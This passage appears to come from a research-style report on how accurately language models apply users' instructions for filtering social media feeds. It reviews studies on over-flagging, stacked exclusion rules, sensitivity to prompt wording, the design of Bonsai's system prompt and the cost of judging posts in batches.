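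No published study appears to have tested the same model on the same social media posts with both a negative instruction and a positive question. The result from Azizi and colleagues favours the positive question, but only for small classifiers that miss the negation entirely. A large model that already processes "no politics" correctly might not benefit from the positive wording.

Research on screening academic papers is partly comparable, since reviewers also use written criteria for what to include and exclude. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a review in which papers needed to meet only one of two criteria, but language models sometimes rejected papers that met just one. The researchers then had a model judge each criterion separately and combined the answers in code, which revealed four cases of lost evidence. They also noticed that models usually treated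 separate criteria as all required but sometimes accepted any one of them, an inconsistency that combining the answers in code avoids.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that models had trouble with criteria that contained several conditions. When one criterion covered both a paper's language and its content, the model overlooked the language. The researchers recommend one condition per criterion. But rewording their criteria raised the average F1 score only from 0.16 to 0.19, so unclear criteria explained little of the poor performance.

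Asking separate questions helps most when an instruction contains an exception. "No politics, but keep climate science" becomes "Is this post mainly about politics?" and "Is this post about climate science?", and the code removes a post if the model answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The second question adds another chance of error. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the filter will remove about 90% of the political posts that aren't about climate science.

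The report on the climate bill gets "yes" to both questions, so this rule keeps it, whether or not the user wanted it. A model that judges the whole instruction at once might keep one such report and remove the next. With separate questions, the system can identify the combination of answers that the instruction doesn't address and ask the user about it before filtering anything.

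## Tests on definitions written by moderators and researchers

Rephrasing "no politics" as "Is this post about politics?" removes the negation but doesn't define what counts as politics. Platforms have the same problem with words like "rude" or "hateful", so they write definitions. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model for labelling content, describes the policies used by front-line moderators as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgement. Tests that use such definitions include far more posts than tests of personal instructions, and they show how well a model sorts posts when the instruction is carefully written.

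Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the answer.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* gave seven models, the newest from 2025, one-sentence definitions from Bluesky's moderation service. The service defined a rude post, for example, as "rude or impolite, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". The models agreed with the service's decisions on 84% to 98% of posts. For rudeness alone, the range was 84% to 91%, about as often as the service and two of the researchers agreed with one another (83% to 92%).

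*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, goes to content that breaks a policy, using language models to label sampled items. In an internal test against labels from policy experts, the models' F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers' score.

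The third result looks much worse. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to judge the toxicity of comments on news sites. Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments and Sonnet about 61,000. Kappa against the majority vote of crowdworkers who had answered the same question was 0.25 for Haiku and 0.23 for Sonnet.

### How much the mix of posts explains

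Part of the conflict between these results comes from the choice of measure. Haiku flagged 65% of the comments that the crowd considered toxic and 19% of the others. Since only 7.6% of comments were toxic, Haiku and the crowd agreed on about 80% of all comments, which is not far below the low end of the Bluesky range. Kappa is low because it corrects for chance agreement, and toxic comments were so rare that a model that flagged nothing would have agreed with the crowd on 92% of comments.

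The Bluesky test's rudeness set contained 520 posts that moderators had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label, so about 40% were labelled rude. In the researchers' sample of 4.3 million text posts, the service had labelled only 26 as rude, or about six in a million. Many rude posts never get a label, but the true share of rude posts is certainly far below 40%.

If 40% of the news comments had been toxic, to match the Bluesky mix, and Haiku had made errors at the same rates, its kappa would have been about 0.47 instead of 0.25. The Bluesky models' agreement on rudeness corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.67 to 0.81, assuming they flagged about as many posts as the moderators did. By this estimate, the difference in mix accounts for around half or less of the gap between Haiku and the Bluesky models.

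The selection also made individual posts easier to classify. Moderators had noticed and acted on the labelled posts, while most random posts are plainly harmless. The researchers left out replies and posts with links, mentions, images or other languages, which removed many posts that depend on context outside the text. News comments, by contrast, come from arguments, and many fall between friendly and abusive.

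*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* shows how the selection of posts affects results on a single platform. The researchers collected three sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts: random posts, posts the moderation service had labelled, and unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones. Two researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements. Four models then judged the same posts using a policy of about 3,000 words. The last column below gives the score of a filter that flags every post.

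| Posts | Unsafe, according to the researchers | F1 of the four models | F1 if a filter flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.41–0.60 | 0.05 |
| Similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 0.77–0.83 | 0.51 |
| Already labelled | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.91 |

An F1 of 0.92 on the labelled posts is therefore very weak evidence, because a filter that ignores what the posts say gets 0.91. The random posts are closest to what a feed contains. Gemini 3.5 did best on them, with precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.67, so nearly half of the posts it flagged were acceptable and it missed a third of the unsafe ones. GPT-5.6 had precision of 0.31 and recall of 0.58. These figures are imprecise because only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so one more miss would lower recall by about four percentage points.

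The models flagged none of another 1,000 posts, which came from verified news organisations, universities and similar accounts. A developer who tested only on posts like those would conclude that wrongful removals never happen.

False alarms may lower precision less for a rule that excludes a topic such as politics than for a rule against abuse, because political posts are probably much more common in many feeds than unsafe posts are on Bluesky.

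### Whose judgement is the standard

The rest of the gap depends on whose labels the researchers treated as correct and how closely the instruction reflected them.

At Pinterest, policy experts label the reference set and review the prompt, and the company uses disagreements to revise the prompt. It uses a measurement only once the model's errors are within set limits. The published results are therefore for systems that Pinterest could adjust to the experts' standard beforehand. The table shows differences in F1, in percentage points, from a single trained reviewer who was not a policy expert.

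| Who labelled | Policy area A | Policy area B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −1.8 | −0.6 |

"Close to human" accurately describes only some of the rows. In area A, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 found was 14 percentage points lower than the human reviewer's. The paper keeps the absolute scores confidential, so readers can't tell whether a model that came close to the reviewer was being compared with an excellent reviewer or a mediocre one. Tuning doesn't fully explain the good results, because the prompt for area B had not yet gone through expert review. However, the experts had written a policy to guide their own labeling.

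Nobody fitted the main prompts in the news study to the crowd's labels in this way. The models received the same question and definitions as the crowdworkers. A toxic comment was defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Whether a comment fits that definition depends on the reader's tolerance, which varies, and most comments had only four raters. When Yue and Vance compared one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the others, kappa was only 0.43.

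But disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the models' errors. Some small classifiers trained partly on these crowd labels reached a kappa of 0.71, so the labels were consistent enough for software to learn from. The models' answers weren't random either. When Haiku relabelled a sample of comments, only 2.4% of its decisions changed.

Most of Haiku's errors came from flagging too many comments. It called 22.3% of comments toxic and Sonnet called 27.1% toxic, compared with 7.6% for the crowd. Nearly four in five of the comments Haiku flagged were not toxic by the crowd's standard. Yue and Vance also had both models rate each comment from 0 to 100, then flagged only the highest-rated comments, as many as the crowd had flagged. Kappa rose to 0.31 for Haiku and 0.33 for Sonnet. The stricter cut-off helped, but many of the comments the models flagged still differed from the crowd's.

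One reason is that the models treated comments that addressed somebody as attacks. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered acceptable, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Even among comments to which no rater had objected in any way, Haiku flagged 43% of those with four or more such words, so it was not just applying a stricter standard that some raters shared.

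Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample reduced Haiku's false alarm rate from 18.8% to 15.8%, so the word accounts for only about a sixth of the false alarms.

#### What happened when the models saw the parent comment

Yue and Vance tested whether showing the models the comment being replied to would fix the over-flagging, since a reply can look hostile on its own but harmless in context.

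| Model and what it saw | Comments judged | Share flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, comment alone | all | 22.3% | 0.25 |
| Haiku, with the parent | replies only | 30.9% | 0.18 |
| Sonnet, comment alone | all in a 5% sample | 27.1% | 0.23 |
| Sonnet, with the parent | replies only in the same sample | 30.0% | 0.20 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a comment that starts a thread has no parent, but Haiku's figures still show that context increased flagging. Replies made up 78% of comments, so Haiku flagged at most 28.5% of replies when it saw them alone, assuming it flagged none of the comments that started threads. It flagged 30.9% of replies when it also saw the parent.

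Context had the opposite effect on people. In a separate set of 9,903 replies, crowdworkers who saw the parent called 1.2% of them toxic, while those who saw only the reply called 7.2% toxic. The kappas in the table may understate how well the models did with the parent, since the reference labels came from people who hadn't seen it. But if those people had seen the parent, the gap between the models' flagging rate and the human rate would have been even larger.

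Sending the model the thread above a post therefore won't necessarily improve how it filters a feed. The thread can supply missing information, but it also gives the model a second text that can affect its decision. A filter for "no arguments" might start hiding polite replies because the comments above them are angry.

### Several rules at once

Each of these tests used one definition or a short list of categories. A person's instruction often contains several exclusions, and the model's errors on them add up even if it handles each one well.

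Suppose a user excludes five topics, and each exclusion wrongly hides 3% of the posts the user wants. If the errors are independent, a wanted post has a 0.97⁵, or about 86%, chance of passing all five exclusions, so the filter hides about 14% of wanted posts. Ten such exclusions would hide about 26%. To keep the total at 3% with five exclusions, each one could wrongly hide at most about 0.6%.

The assumption of independence is not critical here. The total would be 15% if the five exclusions never made a mistake on the same post, and 3% if they all made mistakes on exactly the same posts. Real errors probably overlap somewhat, because a heated post about a strike could wrongly trigger the exclusions for politics, outrage and bad news.

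Unlike wrongful removals, misses become less likely as a post matches more exclusions. If each exclusion independently misses 10% of the posts it should catch, a post that matches two of them has a 1% chance of getting past both. A long list of exclusions therefore tends to produce more wrongful removals without letting more unwanted posts through.

This arithmetic assumes that the model applies each rule as well in a long list as it does alone. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are open-weight models that OpenAI trained to classify text under whatever policy a developer supplies. The larger of the two scored 46.3%, the smaller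 one 43.6%, the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI model 52.2%.

Those scores are hard to interpret because the report doesn't give the number of policies. If there were four and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean the model was right about each policy 82% of the time. With ten policies, it would mean 93%. The accompanying guide, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), reports "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" from adding policies to a prompt, but gives no figures.

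In a larger test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 chatbot conversations with three sets of rules and asked models to list every rule that the conversation broke. The first set averaged about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and extra conditions, for about 29 in all. The third had about 33 rules written in invented terms that the text defined. Models also judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. The table gives the share of conversations for which a model's list was exactly right.

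| Model and method | About 16 rules | About 29, with exceptions | About 33, in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all rules together | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules together | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The longer list of rules could by itself explain GPT-5.5's drop from 54.0% to 35.3%, without any confusion from exceptions, because it gave the model more chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent, both scores correspond to judging roughly 96% of individual rules correctly. The third score corresponds to about 94%, so GPT-5.5 did get worse at individual rules there. The smaller model's accuracy per rule fell from about 94% to 87% when the list grew and included exceptions, and judging rules separately prevented most of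 that loss. Splitting up the rules would help most when a small model is given a long instruction.

An exact match is also a stricter test than filtering a feed requires. If a post breaks the rules on both politics and outrage, and the model flags only the outrage, a hard exclusion still hides the post. The conversations broke about six rules each on average, whereas most posts in a feed would match none of the user's exclusions. GPT-5.5's 54% therefore doesn't mean that it would misjudge nearly half of the posts in a feed with 16 exclusions.

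The kinds of mistake probably carry over better than the rates. When the rules were separate, a common error was to react to a word without checking who said it or whether the speaker agreed with the claim. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim it had only quoted or had denied. When rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Under "no politics, but keep climate science", a model that made this mistake might keep a party's campaign post because it contains the words "climate targets".

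These results are scored against an unusual standard, the majority vote of three language models on which rules each conversation had broken. Language models also wrote the conversations and the rules. Human experts checked samples and agreed with more than 90% of the labels. That is reassuring, but errors in even a few per cent of the labels would matter a lot when a model has to match a whole list of them.

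One way to shorten the list is to select the rules that seem relevant to a post before the model sees them. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tried this with the rules of large online communities. With all the rules, a model called Jev-compact gave the right result for 43.9% of posts that broke one and left 63.2% of acceptable posts alone. With only the selected rules, it gave the right result for 28.7% of posts that broke one and left 87.6% of acceptable posts alone. The overall score is the average of these two percentages, so a model that never found a violation would score 50. Selecting rules raised Jev-compact's score from 53.6 to 58.2, but the model caught far fewer violations, so it would be a worse filter for someone whose main concern is never seeing a particular topic.

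### Following the definition or following the word

If a policy bans "hate speech" and defines it in roughly the usual way, a model can ignore the definition and still do well. Ignoring the definition lowers accuracy only when the writer means something unusual by a term, as people often do in instructions for their own feeds.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a good way to test whether a model follows the written policy. It keeps an image the same and changes the policy so that the correct decision flips. A model that applies a fixed standard of harm instead of the policy will give the same answer both times, so one of them will be wrong. Researchers could test the sorting of feeds in the same way, by pairing one post about a teachers' strike with an instruction that counts labour disputes as politics and another that counts only parties and elections.

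The test by Zhang and colleagues uses invented terms for a similar purpose, because a model can't have a prior idea of what a newly made-up word means. GPT-5.5's fall to 12.9% suggests that even strong models rely on familiar meanings, though the test also had longer rules and slightly more of them.

Models trained for one definition of harm are particularly hard to redirect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested Llama Guard 4, a safety model with its own list of harms. Its F1 on random Bluesky posts was 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the harmless posts from verified organisations with its own list and 4% with Bluesky's policy. A product that used such a model to apply users' instructions would still filter partly by the model's built-in list.

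General-purpose models do make use of detailed rules. The same study compared a prompt that contained only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels with prompts that added detailed rules. Adding the rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Without the rules, the models flagged far more posts than the human judges did. This is a bad sign for short instructions, because it suggests that a model tends to interpret a brief definition broadly.

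But more detail doesn't always make a model more lenient. In Pinterest's policy area A, GPT-5.4 with the complete policy document found more violations than the version with the high reasoning setting, but also raised more false alarms. The effect depends on whether the added text mostly describes exceptions or more kinds of violations.

Two models can also apply different parts of the same long policy. The researchers asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules behind their decisions on labelled Bluesky posts. Where Gemma classified a post as rude and Qwen classified it as safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude" and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules, though many of the others may not have applied to these posts. A model's stated reasons also may not be its real ones.

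Two of the researchers then judged which decision was right in cases where the models disagreed. The definition had settled nearly all the easy posts, but the two researchers' agreement on these was poor, with a kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.81 between the original annotators on the full collection. When the dispute was over whether a post was rude or safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

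### From a shared policy to one person's sentence

A user's instruction is far shorter than any of these policies, and one like "No politics" contains no definitions or examples. Pinterest's prompt is about 3,000 tokens long. OpenAI's guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens for gpt-oss-safeguard, with definitions of key terms and examples from both sides of the boundary.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested the effect of removing detail from a policy. Replacing the section on a particular kind of content with a one-sentence description lowered accuracy in three of the four areas tested. The detail helped most with exploitative and offensive images, where it listed concrete signs and common edge cases. Even a careful summary lowered F1 by one or two points in two areas, apparently because it left out rare qualifications that decided borderline cases.

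A developer could supply the missing detail by putting a full definition of politics in the system prompt. Decisions would become more consistent, and fewer posts about school meals or the weather might disappear, but the definition would be the developer's rather than the user's. A company can decide what violates its platform's policy and train its reviewers accordingly, but nobody can decide in the same way whether a particular user minds reading about a nurses' strike, a judge's memoirs or a minister's new dog. Wang and colleagues found wide disagreement even when people judged the same comments for the same imagined channel.

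Still, scores on shared definitions are some evidence of how well a model will apply personal filters. A model that misses a third of unsafe posts when given a 3,000-word policy is unlikely to handle "nothing nasty" well. Exclusions based on subject matter should be easier, since recognising a post about an election usually takes less judgement than recognising one that is rude without constructive purpose. The scores are most useful for rejecting models that over-flag ordinary posts, provided that the test used random posts and an instruction similar in length to the user's.

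These studies are a much weaker guide to borderline posts. Suppose a model and a user agree on every post that is clearly political or clearly not, and such posts make up 90% of the feed. If they agree on half of the remaining 10%, overall agreement is 95%, which would be an excellent result in any of these studies. But the model would still sort 50 of every 1,000 posts wrongly, and a better definition of politics would correct those errors only if it were the user's own.

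## How wording and prompt structure change the result

Someone whose "no politics" filter sorts posts wrongly will probably reword it. Some edits change the rule, for example by adding that strikes don't count as politics. Others, such as "avoid political content", only rephrase it and ideally wouldn't change the feed. The developer's system prompt, which users don't control, surrounds their instruction, and its wording can also affect how the model sorts the same posts.

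### The same rule in different words

*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on prompt wording. It tested three models available by mid-2023, including GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. The researchers collected 362,928 labels for comments, film reviews, tweets and headlines, using up to 16 versions of each prompt. Some versions were paraphrases with about half the words, and the researchers checked that these weren't missing information. The effect of shortening prompts varied by task. On average, the short versions lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy at spotting toxic comments from 73% to 69%, but raised its accuracy at rating film reviews from 39% to 43%.

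Recent models still change some labels when only the wording changes. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 on six concepts that researchers define differently. The models labelled the same texts using several published definitions of each concept and paraphrases that kept a definition's requirements. The possible labels were "include", "exclude" and "indeterminate". The table shows the average share of labels that differed between two prompts, with the range across the three models.

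| Concept | Paraphrases of one definition | Rival definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 5.6–12.0% | 39.5–47.1% |
| Assassination | 11.7–15.2% | 40.3–53.7% |
| Terrorism | 10.9–13.9% | 22.1–41.1% |
| Hate speech | 1.4–2.2% | 2.9–5.0% |
| Climate contrarianism | 7.6–11.8% | 19.9–30.4% |
| Fake news | 4.9–22.2% | 14.3–61.0% |

The texts for the first three concepts deliberately included borderline cases, which probably raised both figures. The highest figures for fake news come from a fault in how Claude Sonnet 5 handled batches of texts.

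Some of Claude Sonnet 5's changes in the paraphrase column come from randomness rather than wording. The model ran without any control over its randomness, and the researchers later repeated 182 of its judgements with identical prompts. On protest texts, 5% of the labels changed, compared with 12% for a paraphrase. On assassination texts, both figures were about 12%, so rewording the definition changed no more labels than running the same prompt again. Gemma and Qwen ran with their randomness turned off, so wording probably does explain their changes. Someone who edits an instruction and then sees different posts may credit the edit with a change that would have happened anyway.

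The models found hate speech in at most 3.3% of those texts, so the low figure for hate speech can still mean substantial disagreement about which posts to hide. For example, suppose two wordings of an exclusion each hide 30 posts in 1,000 and disagree on 16. Each wording then hides eight posts that the other shows, more than a quarter of the posts it hides.

Mamaev and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, but disagreement between paraphrases sets a minimum for the number of errors. When two wordings of one rule give a text different labels, at most one of the labels can be right. If wordings A and B disagree on a share d of the texts, then

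error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ d

If two wordings label 12% of the texts differently (d = 12%), at least one of them must be wrong on 6% of the texts or more, whatever the right labels are. They can still be equally accurate, for example if each is wrong on a different 6% of the texts. A developer who compared only their accuracy would then miss that the choice of wording changes which posts a user sees.

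Some kinds of rewording seem to matter more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares several phrasings of one annotation prompt. Swapping synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and restructuring the clauses changed them by 8 to 28 points, depending on the phrasing used for comparison.

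These experiments used different texts and prompts, so it is hard to tell how much sensitivity to wording has fallen. The largest differences come from older or smaller models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the largest Llama 2 chat model, which dates from 2023. That model's scores also varied slightly more from prompt to prompt than those of the smallest Llama 2, so size alone did not make a model less sensitive to wording. Except on fake news, the recent models in the table changed between 1% and 15% of their labels after a paraphrase. A user might well notice changes of that size, although most posts would keep the same label.

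### Why borderline posts change most

Posts whose labels change when the prompt changes tend to be ones that people also disagree about. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies by hand and had 13 models label them under the same written rules. For most of the models, small changes to the prompt altered significantly more labels on texts the three researchers had disagreed about than on texts they had agreed on. A post about an election result will probably get the same label under any sensible wording of "no politics", but a joke about the Senate may not.

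This may help to explain why wording seems hardly to matter in *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The paper repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and 199 prompts, and tested how often the models' labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion, for instance about whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. Even with the best models, this happened for about 31% of hypotheses. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in that risk, compared with 21% for task characteristics.

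But the researchers had removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed, and wording probably matters most for those texts. Their measure also depends on totals, so it may not change at all if a new wording wrongly hides ten posts and restores ten others, even though the user's feed changes.

The same study found that anyone who could choose among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt could produce a false "significant" result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Even when wording has little effect on average, it can greatly change the result for someone who tries many versions and keeps the one they like. A user who rewords an instruction until the feed looks right is doing something similar. They can judge each version only by the posts it leaves visible.

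### Adding a definition or an exception

Changing what a rule means has a much larger effect than rewording it. For every concept and every model, rival definitions changed more labels than paraphrases did, which suggests the models were using the definitions they received and not just a default meaning of the concept.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, included labour strikes in its 2021 definition of a protest but not in its 2024 one. Comparing results under the two definitions is close to comparing a topic with the same topic plus an exception. Gemma, Qwen and Claude Sonnet 5 all counted a report of nurses picketing a hospital as a protest under the 2021 definition, but excluded it under the 2024 one, citing the rule about strikes. Across 3,249 texts, switching to the 2024 definition moved 264 of Gemma's answers from "include" to "exclude" and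 10 the other way. The figures were 284 and 8 for Qwen, and 309 and 14 for Claude Sonnet 5.

The new exception may also have led Claude Sonnet 5 to include texts it had previously labelled "indeterminate". The model moved a net 295 texts from "include" to "exclude", but its total of included texts fell by only about 55, so it must have moved around 240 more texts from "indeterminate" to "include" than in the opposite direction. The exception may not be the cause, since the two definitions could differ in other ways and this model's labels vary between runs. Still, after adding an exception to a filter, it is worth checking other posts as well as those the exception was meant to cover.

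Another pair of definitions allows a check that needs no correct labels. One counts both attempted and successful assassinations and the other only successful ones, so any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. When the models included a text under the stricter definition, they included it under the looser one only 90% to 96% of the time, and in the remaining cases their answers were contradictory. The models had answered at least 48 of 50 questions about the protest and assassination rules correctly, so they could describe the rules better than they applied them. A feed developer could run the same check, because any post that "no politics" lets through should also get through under "no politics, but keep climate science".

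More explicit rules can improve agreement as well as change labels. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The coders were the researchers themselves, so writing the new rules may have helped them agree with each other. That can't explain why agreement between the coders and most of the recent models also rose, reaching between 0.54 and 0.64 for several models. Two older and smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer rules.

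*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) tested small models and found that minimal prompts often did no better than chance, while full instructions gave more consistent results. When a user gives a feed a two-word instruction, the system prompt still explains the task, so the full prompt isn't minimal in this sense, but most of its wording comes from the developer.

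### The form of the answer

Developers also choose what the model returns. In the experiment by Atreja and colleagues, asking GPT-3.5 for a numerical score instead of a label lowered its accuracy on toxic comments from 74% to 69%. Asking it to explain its answers made almost no difference for toxic comments, but for film reviews it raised the share the model called neutral from 20% to 54% and lowered accuracy from 46% to 36%.

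Bonsai and the feed elicitation system both prompt the model for numerical scores. Newer models may handle numbers well enough to avoid this loss. Scores also let a developer make a filter stricter by moving the cut-off, without changing the prompt.

Even the order of the options can matter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small open models that answered with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". Swapping the letters cut Llama 3.1 8B's false alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 33%. On another benchmark, the swap reduced the share of acceptable items that Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of bad items it missed from 6% to 46%. Paraphrasing the policy barely affected Gemma on that benchmark. A user of such a filter could therefore reword an instruction many times without finding the cause of the problem.

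### How Bonsai's instructions pull apart

Bonsai's published system prompt is about 500 words long. Suppose a user has put "politics" under "never show", and a baker posts, "Flour has gone up again since the tariffs, so here's my cheapest loaf." Several lines of the prompt are relevant to this post.

| Line in the system prompt | What it implies for the baker's post |
|---|---|
| Exclude a post that relates to a "never show" topic "at all" | Hide it, since tariffs are government policy |
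| "Look for indirect references and related concepts" | Hide it |
| Consider "the main topic, theme, and context" | Keep it, since it is a recipe |
| "Only exclude content that is clearly unwanted" | Keep it |
| When in doubt about neutral content, answer "yes:3" | Keep it, if it counts as neutral |

This is an analysis of the prompt's wording, not a measured result. The model may settle the conflict the same way every time.

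The prompt partly solves this by having the model check for "never show" topics first and include a post by default only if no exclusion matches. But the steps don't define a match, so they don't settle whether the baker's post is one. The prompt also includes the instruction to "be more strict with exclusions", which could mean hiding anything near the topic or hiding only posts that closely match it.

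The order of steps also creates a problem for exceptions. If someone lists "politics" under "never show" and "climate science" as a strong preference, a report on a climate bill fails at the first step, and the preference is never applied. The entries are free text, so the user could write "politics, except posts about climate science" under "never show". Few users would know to do this without reading the system prompt.

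A developer could fix the main conflict by telling the model, in one sentence, that a post matches only if the topic is its main subject. This adds perhaps 20 tokens to each request, but applies the same interpretation to every user. Asking each user whether to hide every mention of the topic or only posts mainly about it works better, though it requires an extra question.

Any such rewrite needs testing, because rewording a system prompt can change results even when its rules stay the same. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether AI could affect particular job tasks. Three rewordings of the system prompt, which kept every threshold and rule, changed between 11% and 16% of the yes-or-no labels on 1,000 tasks. Those tasks aren't social media posts, and the sample gave borderline levels as much weight as clear ones. Still, a feed developer who tidies up a system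 prompt could alter thousands of feeds without their owners changing anything.

### Judging relevance before quality

An exclusion can also conflict with the user's other preferences, which is why Popowski and colleagues judge relevance and quality in separate passes. They give no figures for how often a single prompt let through posts on unwanted topics because the posts met the other criteria. As a hypothetical example, suppose the instruction asks for clear science posts that cite a source and contain no politics. If the model in effect averages four scores, a political post that does well on the other three could still rank high.

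| Post | Science | Clear | Sourced | Free of politics | Single prompt | Exclusion checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coral study, explained well, with a link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A Senate vote on telescope funding, explained well, with a link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Removed |
| A muddled post about eclipses, with no link | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With a single prompt, the post about the Senate vote ranks above the post about eclipses, even though only the Senate post breaks an exclusion. If the exclusion had five times the weight of the other criteria, the Senate post would score 0.38 and the eclipse post 0.81, but the Senate post could still appear in the feed when there are few other posts. Averaging can only lower a post's score, however large the weight, so a hard exclusion needs a separate step that can remove a post regardless of its other scores.

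The prompts that Popowski and colleagues published separate the two passes less cleanly than the reasoning behind them suggests. For the first pass, a model writes a short paragraph of potentially relevant topics, including neighbouring ones, without any qualifications. The list of things to avoid appears only in the second prompt, alongside the qualities that earn a high score. For the science feed, the first paragraph might well mention science policy, so the post about the Senate vote would reach the second pass, where the exclusion again competes with the post's merits. A developer who wants a hard exclusion would do better to check it in a separate pass.

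How many requests a second pass saves or adds depends on how many posts the first one removes. Checking 10,000 posts in batches of ten takes 1,000 requests, and if 300 posts pass, rating them singly takes 300 more. The total is 1,300 requests, compared with 10,000 for rating every post singly. But for someone who wants everything from the accounts they follow except politics, the first pass removes little. With 2,000 candidates, 200 of them political, checking and then rating posts one at a time takes 3,800 requests instead of 2,000. A wanted post also has to get through both passes, so wrongful removals add up, as they do when a user lists several exclusions.

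### One post at a time or several

Bonsai judges each post in a separate request, so the model processes the long system prompt again for every post. The relevance check in the feed elicitation system handles ten posts at once. Its prompt resembles a computer program and includes the instruction to "clear your memory of all posts" before judging each one. The model can't really do this, because the other posts are still in its input. But Popowski and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the results agreed closely with those from judging posts one at a time, and much more closely than the results from a simpler batch prompt did.

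When a model labels many posts at once, it can give them all the same unreliable label. Mamaev and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts at a time. With one definition of fake news, it labelled every text in four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and every text in the other eight "exclude". When the researchers reran one of the four batches, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". The texts were single sentences that lacked the facts the definition required, so the model had little information to judge them by. A model sorting a feed could have the same problem with photographs without captions and fragments of conversation. Users might tolerate a few scattered errors more easily than losing 50 posts at once.

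Increasing the batch size saves a lot at first, then progressively less. The table assumes 2,000 posts of 60 tokens each and a system prompt of 700 tokens, about the length of Bonsai's.

| Method | Requests | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One post per request | 2,000 | 1,520,000 |
| Ten posts per request | 200 | 260,000 |
| Fifty posts per request | 40 | 148,000 |
| Ten posts per request, repeated five times | 1,000 | 1,300,000 |

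Batches of ten save 83% of the tokens, and batches of fifty raise that only to 90%. Shuffling the posts and taking a majority vote, as *Promptimizer* does with smaller batches, uses up most of the saving (last row). A compromise that uses fewer tokens is to judge posts in batches of ten and rejudge individually only those near the cut-off, though this could miss a batch that fails as a whole.

### What to write in the text box

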